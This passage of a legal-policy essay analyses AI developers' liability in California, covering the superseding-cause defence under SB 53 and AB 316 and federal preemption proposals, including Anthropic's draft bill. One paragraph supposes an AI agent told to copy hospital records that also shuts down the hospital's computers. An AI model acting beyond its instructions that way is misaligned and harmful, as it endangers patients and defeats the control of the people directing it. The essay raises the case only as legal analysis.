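The reply is right that neither act abolishes the superseding-cause defence, but that does not save the defence in the nerve agent case. Even without SB 53, a developer that had tested whether its model could help with chemical weapons would have trouble arguing that such misuse was unforeseeable. The act mainly makes it more likely that evidence of foreseeability will exist and that the victims will find it. The duty requirement is a greater threat to the victims' case, because a judge who finds that the developer owed them no duty can dismiss the case before a jury hears about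 foreseeability.

The suits already in court are likely to test the common law more than these acts. The Florida State shooting happened before SB 53 took effect. The Tumbler Ridge shooting happened six weeks after, but its eight deaths are far below the act's threshold. An earlier ruling on duty supports the victims. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue negligence and product liability claims over her son's suicide after he used the company's chatbot. But her son used the product himself, and no criminal came between him and the company.

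### AB 316 and the defense it does remove

In 2025, California did abolish one defense in AI lawsuits: under AB 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm. Newsom signed the bill, which added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code, two weeks after SB 53, and both took effect on January 1, 2026. AB 316 has no computing or revenue threshold, so it applies to small companies and ordinary users as well as frontier developers.

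Under the same section, a defendant can still raise other defenses and present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the comparative fault of other people. A developer cannot avoid liability by arguing that the model acted by itself, but it can argue that a terrorist used the model and that nobody could have foreseen it.

The line is harder to draw when a criminal gives an agent an order and the agent does something worse. If a thief tells an agent only to copy a hospital's records and it also shuts down the hospital's computers, the developer cannot use the agent's autonomy as a defence. It can still argue that the shutdown was unforeseeable, though the two arguments can sound alike. A sensible judge would admit evidence of what the developer's tests had shown about such behaviour and exclude the bare claim that the agent decided for itself.

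AB 316 is good evidence that SB 53 left the superseding-cause defence in place. In the same session that it passed SB 53, the California legislature used AB 316 to abolish one specific defence and expressly preserved arguments about causation and other people's fault. If it had wanted SB 53 to stop developers from blaming criminals, it could have barred that argument just as explicitly. The inference isn't conclusive, because the two bills had different authors and purposes. AB 316 also protects the remaining defences only from its own provisions, so a later statute could still remove them.

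### Federal proposals that could displace state tort law

Congress could change this by preempting state law. Most of the recent proposals would preempt state AI statutes and leave negligence suits alone.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it would preempt, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model. Development means what a developer does before deployment. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

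Trahan's office also says that common-law remedies, including product liability claims, would survive. Victims could no longer use SB 53 as proof of carelessness, because by its own terms it does not apply where federal law preempts it. The federal act might serve as proof instead, because like SB 53 it would require large developers to follow their own frameworks, and California's Evidence Code presumes carelessness from violations of federal as well as state law. However, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says that licensed auditors would be immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited, so victims could not sue them for carelessness.

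According to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft says that no state may "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law or regulation of the kind it prohibits. Congress had used almost the same words for boat safety standards, and in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002) the Supreme Court held that they did not bar a tort suit over a missing propeller guard. That precedent favors victims even apart from the draft's savings clause.

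In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court barred a suit over a missing airbag even though the federal law on car safety preserved common-law liability. Regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint, and a verdict for the plaintiff would have taken away that choice. A developer could similarly argue that a jury should not condemn safeguards that a federally licensed auditor had accepted. The argument would be weak unless the Commerce Department had deliberately given developers a choice of safeguards, but the draft would give the department power to make rules, which could include such a choice.

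It is also unclear whether a state could still pass its own rule on superseding cause. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, notes that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts have no firm precedent to follow. A state law that barred developers from citing a criminal's misuse as a superseding cause would probably survive preemption because it would apply to suits over harm after release, but developers would argue that its real purpose was to change how they train models. The preemption wording may also change. By October, Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, was comparing another proposal with a FRONTIER Act from the same two representatives.

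That other proposal was a draft bill Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays that the bill would preempt some state AI laws, and that Anthropic said it represented the policy framework the company had published in June. In that framework, Anthropic (2026) wrote that federal law should not preempt "state statutory or common-law claims", and that complying with a federal regime should not bring immunity, a safe harbor or even a presumption against liability. A bill that followed the framework would leave each state's superseding-cause defense unchanged. But a court would apply the bill's text rather than the framework, and that text is not final. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that after safety advocates criticized the draft,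 Anthropic said it would revise it.

Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released her own framework for catastrophic AI risks in October 2026. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Statement on Trump AI Executive Order* (2025) says she led the fight against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and it criticizes the president's order for "overly broad preemption". Those disputes were mostly about state statutes and regulations, so they are weak evidence of how much preemption of tort claims she would accept.

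The proposal that comes closest to addressing third-party misuse is the White House's National Policy Framework of March 20, 2026, which Latham & Watkins describe as calling for broad preemption of state AI laws. It recommends that Congress stop states from penalizing AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. If Congress enacted that language, courts would have to decide what "penalize" means. The word plainly covers fines and probably punitive damages. Ordinary damages compensate a victim rather than punish the defendant, so the better reading would still allow negligence suits, but developers would certainly argue for a broader one. Even SB 53's fines might survive, since they punish a developer for breaking its own promises, not for the third party's conduct.
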